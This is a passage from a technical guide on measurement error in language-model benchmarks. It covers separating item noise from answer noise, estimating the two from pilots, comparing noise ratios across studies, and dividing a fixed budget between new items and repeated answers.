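| 2 | 0.25–0.27 | 0.10–0.11 |
| 3 | 0.18–0.25 | 0.09–0.11 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Going from two runs to five removes less than half of the error, because the rest comes from having only about 50 problems in each half. The errors are also large relative to σ_w²/σ_b² itself, which was typically about 0.34 on these problems. A two-run pilot is therefore enough to distinguish a test where repeats are nearly useless from one where they would halve the variance, but not to reliably distinguish a ceiling of 1.2 from one of 1.5. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs, which is reasonable for making the first distinction.

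They tested only the components of single models. ω² is harder to estimate when the models are similar, because it is then a small difference between two larger quantities. The next table gives a rough calculation for ω² = 0.02 and answer noise of 0.15 per model. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores, so estimates from pilots with 0/1 scores may be somewhat less accurate.

| Items | Answers per item and model | Answers per model | Standard error of ω̂² |
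|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.014 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 8 | 800 | 0.008 |

With 100 items and two answers each, the standard error is larger than ω² itself. Increasing the answers per item from two to eight helps more than increasing the items from 100 to 400, though both require the same total number of answers. For similar models, a pilot with four to eight answers per item is better than one with the two or three that are enough for estimating single-model components.

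In Wang's simulations, ω² was also the hardest component to estimate. The estimators had relative errors below 25% with 100 items and below 13% with 400, while errors for the answer noise and total variance of paired comparisons were within 10%.

Evaluators can get an interval for any component by resampling items, keeping all the answers to each item together. Using 99 problems and five runs of GPT-4.1, Zhou and colleagues estimated answer noise at 0.055, with a 95% interval from 0.033 to 0.077. A planned design is worth checking against both ends of such an interval.

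### Negative estimates

An estimate of a variance can be negative if it subtracts one noisy number from another, even though the variance itself can't be. If model B had failed item 4 twice in the worked example, ω̂² would have been −0.042 instead of +0.042. A negative estimate means the pilot can't distinguish the component from zero.

Item noise for a single model is usually large enough that its estimate is positive. Zhou and colleagues never got a negative estimate from their pilots of 50 problems, though 0.6% of random subsets of 30 problems gave a zero or negative value. Negative estimates of ω² should be common when comparing near-identical models.

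Replacing a negative ω̂² with zero is fine for display but risky for planning, because it implies that enough repeated answers would remove all the noise. The upper end of the resampling interval is a safer planning value. An average of ω̂² over many pairs of models should include the negative values, because setting them to zero would raise the average.

### Choosing the pilot items

The pilot items should be a random sample of the test, since benchmark files often list items by topic or difficulty. If items come in clusters, such as questions about the same passage, Miller recommends drawing whole clusters. A pilot with one question from each passage would give no information about how strongly scores within a passage are correlated, and the standard error estimated from it for the full test would be too small.

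The repeated answers must also be separate draws. If a provider returns a stored response to a repeated request, or the software reuses a seed, the answers are copies and the answer noise appears to be zero. Zhou and colleagues note that such caching would show up as a ρ near 1, so an evaluator who sees that value at a normal temperature should check the raw answers.

### Using the estimates elsewhere

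The split between the two kinds of noise depends on the temperature, as Wang's results on CRUXEval showed, so a pilot at one temperature is a poor guide to the split at another. Zhou and colleagues sampled at 0.3, below the 0.6 to 1.0 common in similar work, and restricted their estimates to that setting. Changing the prompt mattered less in their data. Switching to a shorter prompt moved the variance ceiling by 0.05 for the median model and by 0.16 at most.

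An estimate of a model's own answer noise can be reused when the model is compared with a new one on the same test and settings, but ω² depends on which two models are compared. An estimate of ω² from two versions of one model will usually be too small for a comparison between different families. Moving to another benchmark changes every component, because the spread of difficulty changes.

When each model answers each item once, the total variance of a paired difference, ω² + σ_A² + σ_B², generalizes better than its individual terms. By Wang's rule, it should be near p(1 − p) for models of similar strength on tests without guessing. A pilot total far from that value is a reason to check for errors before trusting the estimated split between the two kinds of noise.

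### Mixed-effects and Bayesian models

The formulas above are enough for two models with equal numbers of answers per item. Regression models that estimate all the components together are more useful when some answers are missing or there are other sources of noise.

Messing fits a linear mixed-effects model with the R package lme4. The evaluator lists the sources of variation, such as items, prompts and the interaction between items and judges, and the software estimates a variance for each. The evaluator can then predict the standard error of a proposed design by dividing each variance by the number of items, prompts or judges in that design. In one of Messing's tests, a small pilot gave the same broad guidance as a run eight times larger. The mixed models in the NIST report also estimate the difficulty of each item.

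The UK AI Security Institute has built a Bayesian version, which *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It treats the levels of an evaluation (such as domains, benchmarks within them, and items) as nested groups, and assumes that the groups at each level come from a common distribution. Estimates for groups with little data therefore also draw on data from the other groups, which pulls them towards the shared average. The method gives a range of plausible, non-negative values for every component.

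The evaluator must choose a prior for each parameter (a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data), run a simulation, and check that it has converged. The prior matters most when data are scarce. In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, the prior implies that a model's coding and reasoning scores differ by a few points, but the measured scores were 47% and 84%. The 8,025 responses were enough to outweigh the prior for those two scores, but a pilot of 20 might not have been.

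A follow-up study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that this method's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. This stability is useful when agent tests are expensive, but a strong prior would also make estimates stable without making them accurate.

Bayesian models can also relax the assumption that repeated answers are independent draws with a fixed chance of success. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than this assumption predicts, especially for agents. Adding one parameter for the extra variation markedly improved their model's fit on the mathematics test AIME 2025 and the agent test Toolathlon.

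Models for 0/1 scores usually work in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and their variance components are on that scale. An evaluator therefore has to simulate scores from the fitted model and compute σ_b², σ_w² and ω² from them before using the formula for the standard error.

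## How large the two kinds of noise are in practice

Two large sets of measurements gave different results, both correct, because they split the variance of different quantities. Zhou and colleagues studied one model's score and found that item noise dominates, so repeating a test adds little precision. Wang studied the difference between two models and found that answer noise usually dominates, so averaging repeated answers adds a lot.

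Every noise ratio below is the answer-noise variance divided by the item-noise variance at one answer per item, which makes the results comparable. The ratio is σ_w²/σ_b² for one model and (σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω² for a paired difference. At a ratio of 1, unlimited repeats would halve the total variance. Wang reports ratios of standard errors, which must be squared to give variance ratios, so a ratio of two to one becomes 4.

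### One model's score

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 LeetCode problems. Each model wrote five Python solutions to each problem under each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3. LeetCode's judge ran the 15,840 solutions, and only a fully accepted solution scored 1. The summary figures leave out o4-mini, whose temperature users can't set, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash whose output limit changed partway through.

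For the median of the other 14 models, the intraclass correlation was 0.74 and the noise ratio was 0.34. Unlimited repeats would narrow that model's confidence interval by 14% compared with a single run. The models varied widely, as these five show:

| Model | Score | Answer noise | Item noise | Noise ratio | Most that repeats can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.71 | 23% |
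| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0% | 0.048 | 0.088 | 0.54 | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.29 | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 0.030 | 0.215 | 0.14 | 6% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.011 | 0.218 | 0.05 | 2% |

Most of that small gain comes from the first few repeats. With five runs, answer noise made up 6.4% of the median model's remaining variance, so further runs could narrow the interval by only about another 3%. Answer noise was low because, on average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

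The pooled interval for GPT-4.1 is a typical example of the error described in the first section. Treating the model's 495 solutions under one prompt as independent gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width is 18.2 points for performance on new problems of this kind and 4.1 points for performance on these 99 problems. In simulations modelled on Qwen-Plus, nominal 95% pooled intervals contained the population score 67% of the time and the fixed-benchmark score every time.

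Zhou and colleagues also ranked the 16 models and compared each with the next one down, using a paired bootstrap that resampled both problems and runs. Twelve of the 15 adjacent pairs were unresolved at the 95% level. The three resolved pairs had gaps of 6.9 to 8.3 points, and the largest unresolved gap was 5.5 points. The top three models, which scored between 84.0% and 86.7%, could be in any order.

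### The difference between two models

For pairs of models on MATH500, Wang found that the standard error from answer noise was about twice the standard error from item noise, a noise ratio of about 4. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, answer noise tended to be larger than item noise across benchmarks.

The noise ratio was much higher, about 36, for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model). Wang compared them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that a model must fix, and the standard error from answer noise was about six times the one from item noise. The two models were so similar that almost exactly the same issues were hard for both, which left very little item noise in the difference between their scores.

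In that comparison, the better run's lead was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per issue, which is not significant. Wang then averaged each run's scores over five consecutive checkpoints, and the lead rose to 3.5 standard errors. This is close to the 3.6 expected from the noise ratio. If item noise has a variance of 1 and answer noise a variance of 36, averaging five answers cuts the total variance from 37 to 8.2. Successive checkpoints are slightly different models, so averaging over them only approximates averaging repeated answers from one model.

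### Why both results can hold

Pairing removes the variation in question difficulty that two models share but not the noise in their answers, so the ratio of answer noise to question noise can be low for each model separately and high for the difference between them.

Wang's rule that the paired variance is about p(1 − p) lets us convert one ratio into the other. On MATH500, answer noise is about four fifths of the paired variance, so each model contributes about two fifths of p(1 − p). The total variance of one model's score at one answer per item is also p(1 − p), so the remaining three fifths must be item noise. The ratio of answer noise to item noise for a single model is then about 2/3. An evaluator who measured these models one at a time, as Zhou and colleagues did, would find more item noise than answer noise.

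The LeetCode data allow a rough check in the other direction. Gemini 3 Flash leads QwQ-Plus by 8.3 points and came out ahead in 98.9% of the bootstrap samples. Under a normal curve, that probability corresponds to a lead of 2.29 standard errors, so the standard error is 3.6 points and the variance per problem is 0.130. The two models' answer noise adds up to 0.121. With five runs, the bootstrap variance includes 0.36 of that noise, or 0.044. Of the 0.36, 0.20 is there because the scores are averages of five runs, and 0.16 because the bootstrap also resamples the runs. Subtracting 0.044 from 0.130 leaves ω² ≈ 0.086.

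The two models' separate item noise adds up to 0.231, so pairing removed more than 60% of it. The same calculation works for the other two resolved pairs.

| Pair | Noise ratio of each model | Noise ratio of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and QwQ-Plus | 0.71 and 0.41 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 and 0.14 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-Turbo | 0.14 and 0.05 | 0.5 |

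In every row, the ratio is much higher for the difference between the models than for either model alone, so repeated samples help more in a comparison than you would expect from the 14% figure, even on this benchmark.

More runs still wouldn't settle most of the leaderboard. For the first pair, the standard error is about 4.6 points with one run, 3.3 with five and 2.9 with an unlimited number. If ω² is similar for the other pairs, a lead on these 99 problems has to exceed about 5.8 points to be significant, however many times the models run. All 12 unresolved gaps are smaller than that, so resolving them would take more problems.

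### Temperature and all-or-nothing items

The difference between one model and a pair explains most but not all of the gap between the two studies. For a single model, the noise ratio on MATH500 is about 0.67 by the conversion above, compared with 0.34 on the LeetCode problems.

Temperature is one likely reason. Zhou and colleagues sampled at 0.3, and Wang's results on CRUXEval showed that a low temperature turns answer noise into item noise. The excluded o4-mini, which ran at its provider's settings, had noise ratios of 0.54 and 1.11 under the two prompts. The second ratio is higher than any other model's in the study, although o4-mini's output limit also changed between the two halves of the benchmark.

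Zhou and colleagues also expect repeats to help more on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty. Their data can't separate this effect from that of temperature, because they used only one temperature, and a low temperature itself makes a model more likely to get the same result each time it repeats a problem. Separating the two would require running the same problems at several temperatures.

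The items in *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, are less polarised than LeetCode's. Its developers ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Half the scenarios were therefore mixed, compared with a fifth of the items on LeetCode. These results imply answer noise of 0.10 to 0.15 per scenario, two to three times the LeetCode median. The developers picked a mid-range model because they expected its results to vary, so a much stronger or weaker model would probably show less answer noise.

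The overall AgentLens quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100 across the five runs. The share of scenarios passed must have varied far more, because that much answer noise across 32 independent scenarios would give it a standard deviation of about 6 points. A composite index can therefore change little between runs even when the pass rate it includes changes substantially.

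### Coding agents

An agent takes many steps on each task, and an early difference can change all the later steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total.

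The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points and, unlike the gap, doesn't tend to grow with the number of runs. If one run beats another by two or three points, the difference may therefore be due to chance alone.

These figures contain only answer noise, because every run used the same tasks. If tasks are independent within a run, the variance between runs is σ_w²/500, so σ_w² is 500 times the squared standard deviation. Subtracting σ_w² from p(1 − p) gives the item noise. Answer noise averages about 0.094 over the 12 combinations and item noise about 0.098, so the noise ratio is about 1. Ten runs give each standard deviation only to within about a quarter, so the ratios for individual combinations are unreliable.

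The success rates over repeated attempts provide a second estimate of the noise ratio. DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. If the chances of success across tasks follow a beta distribution, the noise ratio is the sum of its two parameters, which is 0.6 to 0.8 for these rates. For Devstral-2 on the simpler nano-agent scaffold, the rates were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%, which imply a ratio of about 0.4. The estimate from the variance between runs may be higher for DeepSWE-preview because of chance, or because something like a busy server affected many tasks in the same run.

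Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the noise, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change which token has the highest probability. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, two runs of the same task typically first differed at token 5 with temperature 1 and at token 56 with temperature 0. Two Qwen3-32B runs at temperature 0 had the same first 93 tokens, but then one searched a single file and ended with a broken patch, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

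The standard deviation was not lower at temperature 0 for any of the six model-and-scaffold pairs, and for some it was higher. The increases could be due to chance, but a large decrease would have been visible. Lowering the temperature also changed what the test measured. DeepSWE-preview's average on nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's hardly changed.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes nine runs per agent when the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a typical value. This holds for the fixed benchmark of 500 tasks. For a claim about similar tasks in general, the formula must also include ω². If ω² were 0.05, nine runs per agent would give a standard error of 1.2 points and a minimum detectable effect of 3.4 points.

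### Agents that search, and agents that talk

Besides GAIA, Mustahsan and colleagues used 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. They gave each model 64 attempts per question. A second model graded the answers, and attempts that ran out of time counted as wrong.

On 50 GAIA questions, the seven models had intraclass correlations of 0.67 to 0.77. After the small correction for averaging described in the previous section, their median noise ratio was 0.36, almost the same as on the LeetCode problems. On FRAMES, eight models had correlations of 0.50 to 0.74 and a median noise ratio of 0.48. So using tools doesn't by itself make answer noise the larger part of a score's variance.

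The most extreme result was GPT-4o's correlation of 0.30 on the hardest level of GAIA, a noise ratio of about 2.4, compared with a correlation of 0.63 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's correlation was low because it failed nearly every question, so its scores hardly differed between questions. GPT-5's results varied more from one attempt to the next, with answer noise of about 0.09 compared with about 0.04 for GPT-4o. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more accurate, but their variances suggest that it was less consistent.

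The same problem affects their advice to trust an accuracy gain only if the intraclass correlation also rises. On FRAMES, GPT-5 scored 77% with a correlation of 0.50, while GPT-4o with search scored 64% with a correlation of 0.74. GPT-5's correlation was lower partly because its answer noise was somewhat higher, but mainly because its item noise was half as large. An intraclass correlation is a poor measure of how reliable a model is, though it helps an evaluator decide how many repeats to run.

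Voice agents appear to be noisier. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 213 customer-service and workplace scenarios with a simulated caller. For accuracy, the median gap between the rate of succeeding at least once in several attempts and the rate of succeeding every time was 0.44. This variation comes partly from the caller and the models that grade the conversation, not only from the agent. The benchmark's software checked each call and replaced those in which the caller had strayed from its script, which made up 12% of attempts in one check.

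Some of the newest benchmarks report only the variation between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) had coding agents build and update 32 web applications, and ran the whole test three times for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On its main grade, the standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Three runs are too few to show that Fable 5 is that much steadier, but the 0.001 gap between the other two models' grades is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

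*AgentSWE* (2026) re-evaluated one unchanged agent four or five times on each of five benchmarks. The standard deviation of its scores ranged from 4.5 on τ³ to 20.8 on PinchBench. If these scores are percentages of tasks passed, n independent tasks can't produce a standard deviation above 50/√n points, so a value of 20.8 would require five tasks or fewer. With more tasks, many must have succeeded or failed together, for example because a tool stopped working during one run. Averaging over tasks wouldn't remove this noise, just as it wouldn't remove noise from a seed shared across items.

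### Percentages that measure something else

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, report that about 54% of the variance in their agents' scores came from repeating the same set-up. The remaining 46% came from differences between set-ups, such as the size of the model and how much the prompt explained. Neither part is item noise, so the split is not a ratio of the two kinds of noise. A narrower range of set-ups would have raised the 54% even if the agents had behaved the same way.

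*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models grade the same fixed responses 50 times and attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to differences between repeats of the same question. Because the responses were fixed, this figure measures noise in the grading. An evaluation that uses such a judge also has noise in the model's own answers, and repeating both the answering and the grading measures the two together.

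### The measurements side by side

The noise ratios in the table are ratios of variances. A dash means the study reports no temperature for that result. The figures for LeetCode pairs and the agent benchmarks are calculated from published results as described above.

| Benchmark | Quantity | Temperature | Noise ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, 14 models | One model's score | 0.3 | 0.34 (range 0.05–0.71) | Zhou and colleagues |
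| GAIA, 50 questions, 7 models | One model's score | – | 0.36 (range 0.30–0.49) | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| FRAMES, 50 questions, 8 models | One model's score | – | 0.48 (range 0.36–1.0) | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified, 12 agent set-ups | One agent's score | 0 to 1.0 | About 1 on average | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| LeetCode, 3 pairs | Paired difference | 0.3 | 0.5–1.4 | Zhou and colleagues |
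| CRUXEval | Paired difference | 0.2 | Below 1 | Wang |
| CRUXEval | Paired difference | 0.8 | Above 1 | Wang |
| MATH500 | Paired difference | – | About 4 | Wang |
| SWE-bench Verified, two training runs from one checkpoint | Paired difference | – | About 36 | Wang |

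## Dividing a fixed budget between items and resamples

An evaluator with a fixed budget can spend it on new items or on resamples, which are further answers to the same items. The best split depends on what an item costs beyond its answers and on whether more items exist. In every case the aim is the smallest variance, because that also gives the most power. If the true difference is δ, a 95% interval excludes zero in the right direction with probability

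Φ(δ/SE − 1.96),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z. For any positive δ, this probability rises as the standard error falls, so the evaluator can choose the best design without guessing how large the difference is.

Most of the examples below use one invented pair of models. Each model has item noise σ_b² = 0.15 and answer noise σ_w² = 0.08, and the difference variance ω² is 0.03. These values are plausible for two similar models that each solve a little under two thirds of the items.

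### New items cost nothing beyond their answers

Suppose each model can give B answers in total, and a new item costs no more than another answer to an old one. With K answers per item there are n = B/K items. Substituting this into the paired variance gives

**Var(mean difference) = (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) × K/B = (Kω² + σ_A² + σ_B²)/B**

Because the total number of answers is fixed, the answer noise is divided by B for any K. The first term grows with K, so one answer per item is best however large the answer noise is. If ω² is zero, K makes no difference.

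This result can seem odd, since resamples exist to reduce answer noise. But an answer to a new item averages out answer noise just as well as an answer to an old item, and it averages out item noise too. For the invented pair with 1,000 answers per model:

| Answers per item (K) | Items | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.38 points |
| 2 | 500 | 1.48 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1.76 points |
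| 10 | 100 | 2.14 points |

With a fixed budget, resampling raises the standard error only slightly when answer noise dominates. At the noise ratio of 36 that Wang found for two training runs from one checkpoint, taking five answers per item instead of one raises it by 5%.

Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule for one model's score. In Messing's budget test on MMLU, making every call three times was 1.6 to 2.4 times more error-prone than a plan that added items first.

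### The items run out

Most evaluators use an existing benchmark, which has a fixed number of items. By the argument above, they should use every item once before answering any item twice. After that, resamples are the only thing left to buy, and the variance is

(ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K)/n,

with n fixed. As K grows, this falls towards a floor of ω²/n. For the invented pair on a benchmark of 500 items:

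| Answers per item (K) | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 points |
| 2 | 1.48 points |
| 4 | 1.18 points |
| 8 | 1.00 points |
| 16 | 0.89 points |
| no limit | 0.77 points |

Miller advises choosing K so that the remaining answer noise is much smaller than the item noise. The noise ratio shows how large K must be. The variance is 1 + (noise ratio)/K times its floor, so it is twice the floor when K equals the noise ratio. For the standard error to be within 10% of its floor, K must be nearly five times the noise ratio. Here the ratio is 0.16/0.03 = 5.3, so each model would need to give about 25 answers per item.

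Before drawing any resamples, an evaluator should compute the floor, which is the standard error that would remain with unlimited resamples. Detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.71 points, which is below the floor in this example. No number of answers to these 500 items would be enough, so the evaluator needs more items or a narrower claim.

### Items that cost something to add

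Someone building a benchmark has to write each item, check that its answer is correct, and perhaps set up software for it. Let c_p be the cost of an item before any model answers it, and c_g the cost of generating and grading one answer. For one model, a budget C pays for n = C/(c_p + Kc_g) items. Multiplying the variance by C gives

(σ_b² + σ_w²/K)(c_p + Kc_g) = σ_b²c_p + σ_w²c_g + Kσ_b²c_g + σ_w²c_p/K.

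Only the last two terms depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, while their product stays the same, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

**K\* = √(σ_w²c_p/(σ_b²c_g))** for one model's score.

In a comparison, both models use the same item, so the evaluator pays c_p once but pays for 2K answers. The product to minimise is (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K)(c_p + 2Kc_g), and the same steps give

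**K\* = √((σ_A² + σ_B²)c_p/(2ω²c_g))** for a paired difference.

If an item costs as much as 50 answers, K\* for the invented models is √(0.08 × 50/0.15) = 5.2 for one score and √(0.16 × 50/0.06) = 11.5 for the difference. K must be a whole number, and moving from K to K + 1 answers lowers the variance only if K(K + 1) is less than K\*². K\*² is 26.7 for one score and 133 for the difference, so the best whole numbers are 5 and 12.

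The budget doesn't appear in either formula. A larger budget should buy more items, each with the same number of answers.

The single-model formula, which Zhou and colleagues use, comes from two-stage sampling in surveys, where a researcher might choose schools and then pupils within them. Experimenters use the same reasoning for trials that assign whole groups to a treatment. In an evaluation, each item is a group and its answers are the subjects. List et al. (2011) explain that the best group size rises with the ratio of the standard deviation within groups to that between groups, and with the square root of the ratio of the fixed cost of a new group to the cost of a subject. It doesn't depend on the budget, so they advise experimenters to choose the group size first and then sample as many groups as they can afford.

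### Why comparisons usually need more resamples

For the hypothetical pair of models, the two models' item noises add up to 0.30. Pairing reduces this to 0.03 but leaves the answer noise unchanged, so the ratio of answer noise to item noise rises from 0.53 for one model to 5.3 for the difference between the two.

K\* increases only 2.2-fold. A tenfold rise in the ratio alone would multiply it by √10, or about 3.2, but each extra round of answers in a comparison requires two answers, while the item still costs the same.

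If the two models have equal answer noise, the paired formula becomes √(σ_w²c_p/(ω²c_g)), which is the single-model formula with ω² in place of σ_b². A comparison therefore needs more resamples per item than a single score only when ω² is below σ_b². If the models also have equal item noise, ω² = 2σ_b²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between their expected scores, so the condition is r > 1/2. The invented pair has r = 0.9, but r may be much closer to 1/2 for unrelated models. For Gemini 3 Flash and QwQ-Plus on the LeetCode problems, ω² was about 0.086 and Gemini's item noise σ_b² was 0.090, so the best K for comparing the two is almost the same as for scoring Gemini alone.

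### The exact number matters little

With a budget worth 37,000 answers and items that cost 50 answers each, the invented pair gives these standard errors:

| Answers per item and model (K) | Items | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 711 | 1.63 points |
| 2 | 685 | 1.27 points |
| 4 | 637 | 1.05 points |
| 8 | 560 | 0.94 points |
| 12 | 500 | 0.93 points |
| 16 | 451 | 0.94 points |
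| 24 | 377 | 0.99 points |

Any K from 8 to 16 is practically as good as 12, though a single answer per item is much worse.

Choosing K too high or too low by a factor of two never raises the variance by more than 12.5%, or the standard error by more than about 6%. In the expanded product above, the two terms containing K both equal the same value, a, at K\*. The two terms without K have the same product, a², so they add up to at least 2a, and the total is at least 4a. Doubling or halving K from K\* changes the K terms from a + a to 2a + a/2. This adds a/2, which is at most 12.5% of the total.

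Because the formula takes a square root, a pilot estimate of ω² that is off by a factor of four makes the calculated K\* off by only a factor of two, and the loss is again at most 6%. Rough estimates of ω² and the cost ratio are therefore enough to choose a good K.

Zhou and colleagues calculate that, at their pooled noise ratio of 0.28, their design of five runs per problem is best if a problem costs about 88 times as much as a generation. If problems were ten times more expensive, five runs would give an interval only 1.3% wider than the best design would, and if they were ten times cheaper, 9% wider. They also say that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 generations, which is where the optimal number of runs, K\*, passes 1. Because the number of runs must be whole, a second run is worthwhile only when K\*² exceeds 2, which happens when a problem costs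 more than about seven generations.

### What counts as the cost of an item

The cost c_p covers only what the evaluator still has to pay. Benchmark makers may have spent hundreds of dollars on each item, but c_p excludes that money for someone who downloads the finished benchmark. The cost of setting up a software environment for each task is part of c_p if every answer can reuse the environment.

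A long prompt also adds more to the cost of a new item than to the cost of a resample, because model providers charge less to process the same prompt again (prompt caching). OpenAI turns caching on by default for supported models and discounts reused input by up to 95%. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for reused input on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. It charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour.

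Caching saves on the prompt but not on the answer. For OpenAI's most capable model, OpenAI's *Compare models* lists $10 per million tokens for storing a prompt, $0.40 for reading it back and $40 for output. Here is the cost of two kinds of item at those prices:

| Prompt and answer length | First answer | Each further answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 and 1,000 tokens | $0.240 | $0.048 |
| 200 and 10,000 tokens | $0.402 | $0.400 |

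With the long prompt cached, each further answer costs a fifth as much as the first. Here c_g is $0.048, and c_p is the extra $0.192 for the first answer, paid once for each model. For the invented pair, K\* is √(0.16 × 0.384/(0.06 × 0.048)) = 4.6, and the best whole number is 5. At equal cost, five answers per item give a standard error 16% lower than one answer per item without caching, even though the items are free. With the short prompt and long answer, caching makes almost no difference and K = 1 remains best.

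The resamples also have to start before the cache expires. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a five-minute cache is timed from the start of a request, so if an answer takes four minutes to generate, the next request must begin within about a minute after it finishes. Caching only saves the work of reading the prompt. The model still samples each answer afresh, so the answers stay independent, unlike the stored responses that can spoil a pilot.

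### Items that come in clusters

If items come in clusters, such as coding tasks from the same repository, the difference variance has two parts. Let ω_c² be the variance between clusters and ω_i² the variance between items in the same cluster. With G clusters, m items in each and K answers per item and model,

**Var(mean difference) = ω_c²/G + ω_i²/(Gm) + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(GmK)**

Adding a cluster reduces all three variance terms, adding an item to an existing cluster reduces the last two, and resampling an item reduces only the last. If the only expense is generating answers, the evaluator should therefore take one item from each available cluster, then add items within clusters, and resample only when the items run out.

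Miller's clustered results show how little the later items in a cluster can add. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, and scores on questions about the same passage have a correlation of about 0.54. Asking four questions per passage instead would cut the number of questions by about three quarters and raise the standard error only from 1.34 to about 1.44.

New clusters usually cost more than new items, since someone has to find and prepare each repository. Let a cluster cost c_c and an item within it c_p. The total cost is G(c_c + mc_p + 2mKc_g), and minimising variance times cost gives

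m\* = √(ω_i²c_c/(ω_c²c_p)) and K\* = √((σ_A² + σ_B²)c_p/(2ω_i²c_g)).

Each formula involves two neighbouring levels. The best number of items per cluster depends on the costs and variances of clusters and items, and the best number of answers per item depends on the costs and variances of items and answers.

Suppose the invented pair's ω² of 0.03 consists of 0.005 between repositories and 0.025 within them. Preparing a repository costs as much as 500 answers, and preparing a task costs as much as 20. Then m\* is 11 and K\* is 8. A budget of 44,800 answers pays for 50 repositories with 11 tasks each, and the standard error is 1.3 points. With 50 tasks per repository, the same budget would pay for only 19 repositories. The benchmark would have 950 tasks instead of 550, but the standard error would be 1.8 points.

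### Repeating only part of an answer

Some systems produce an answer in stages, and an evaluator can repeat the last stage without repeating the first. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested such a system, which searches the web and then answers from the documents it finds. They compared two search policies, one that plans all four queries in advance and one that uses earlier results to choose later queries. The evaluator can add questions, rerun the search for the same question (a new trajectory), or rerun only the answer from the same documents (a new read).

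With Q questions, T trajectories per question and R reads per trajectory, the variance again has three terms: σ_Q²/Q + σ_T²/(QT) + σ_R²/(QTR). The experiments compared three designs on questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two tests that require combining facts. Each design used about 34 million tokens.

| Questions | Trajectories per question | Reads per trajectory | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
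| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

Adding questions was clearly better than adding reads. Extra reads helped little because the answer hardly varied once the documents were fixed. With 174 questions, going from one read to five lowered the standard error only from 1.67 to 1.54.

Ning and colleagues also compared the designs in money, multiplying each design's variance by its fees. With free searches, the design with five reads and the one with the most questions were about equal, at a ratio of 1.01 (95% interval 0.62 to 1.40). Since the five-read design had more than twice the variance, its fees must have been less than half as large for the same number of tokens, probably because of discounts for rereading the same documents. The design with the most questions kept its advantage over extra trajectories at search prices up to $1 per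 1,000 requests.

An evaluator who measures the budget in tokens can therefore choose a different design from one who measures it in dollars. The results come from one pair of policies and one family of models, so the differences may be larger or smaller in other systems. For the larger of the two models tested, the estimated loss from using one read was 9.9% of the variance, with a plausible range of 0 to 57%.

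### When one model costs more than the other

The two models don't need the same number of answers. Suppose an answer costs c_A from model A and c_B from model B. Another dollar spent on A lowers the answer-noise term by about σ_A²/(K_A²c_A), and another dollar on B lowers it by about σ_B²/(K_B²c_B). At the best split these are equal, so

**K_A/K_B = (σ_A/σ_B) × √(c_B/c_A)**

List et al. give the same rule for experiments in which treating a subject costs more than leaving one untreated. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, study trials in which both the number of clusters and their size can differ between the two arms. In a paired evaluation, the models must answer the same items, so only the number of answers per item can differ between models.

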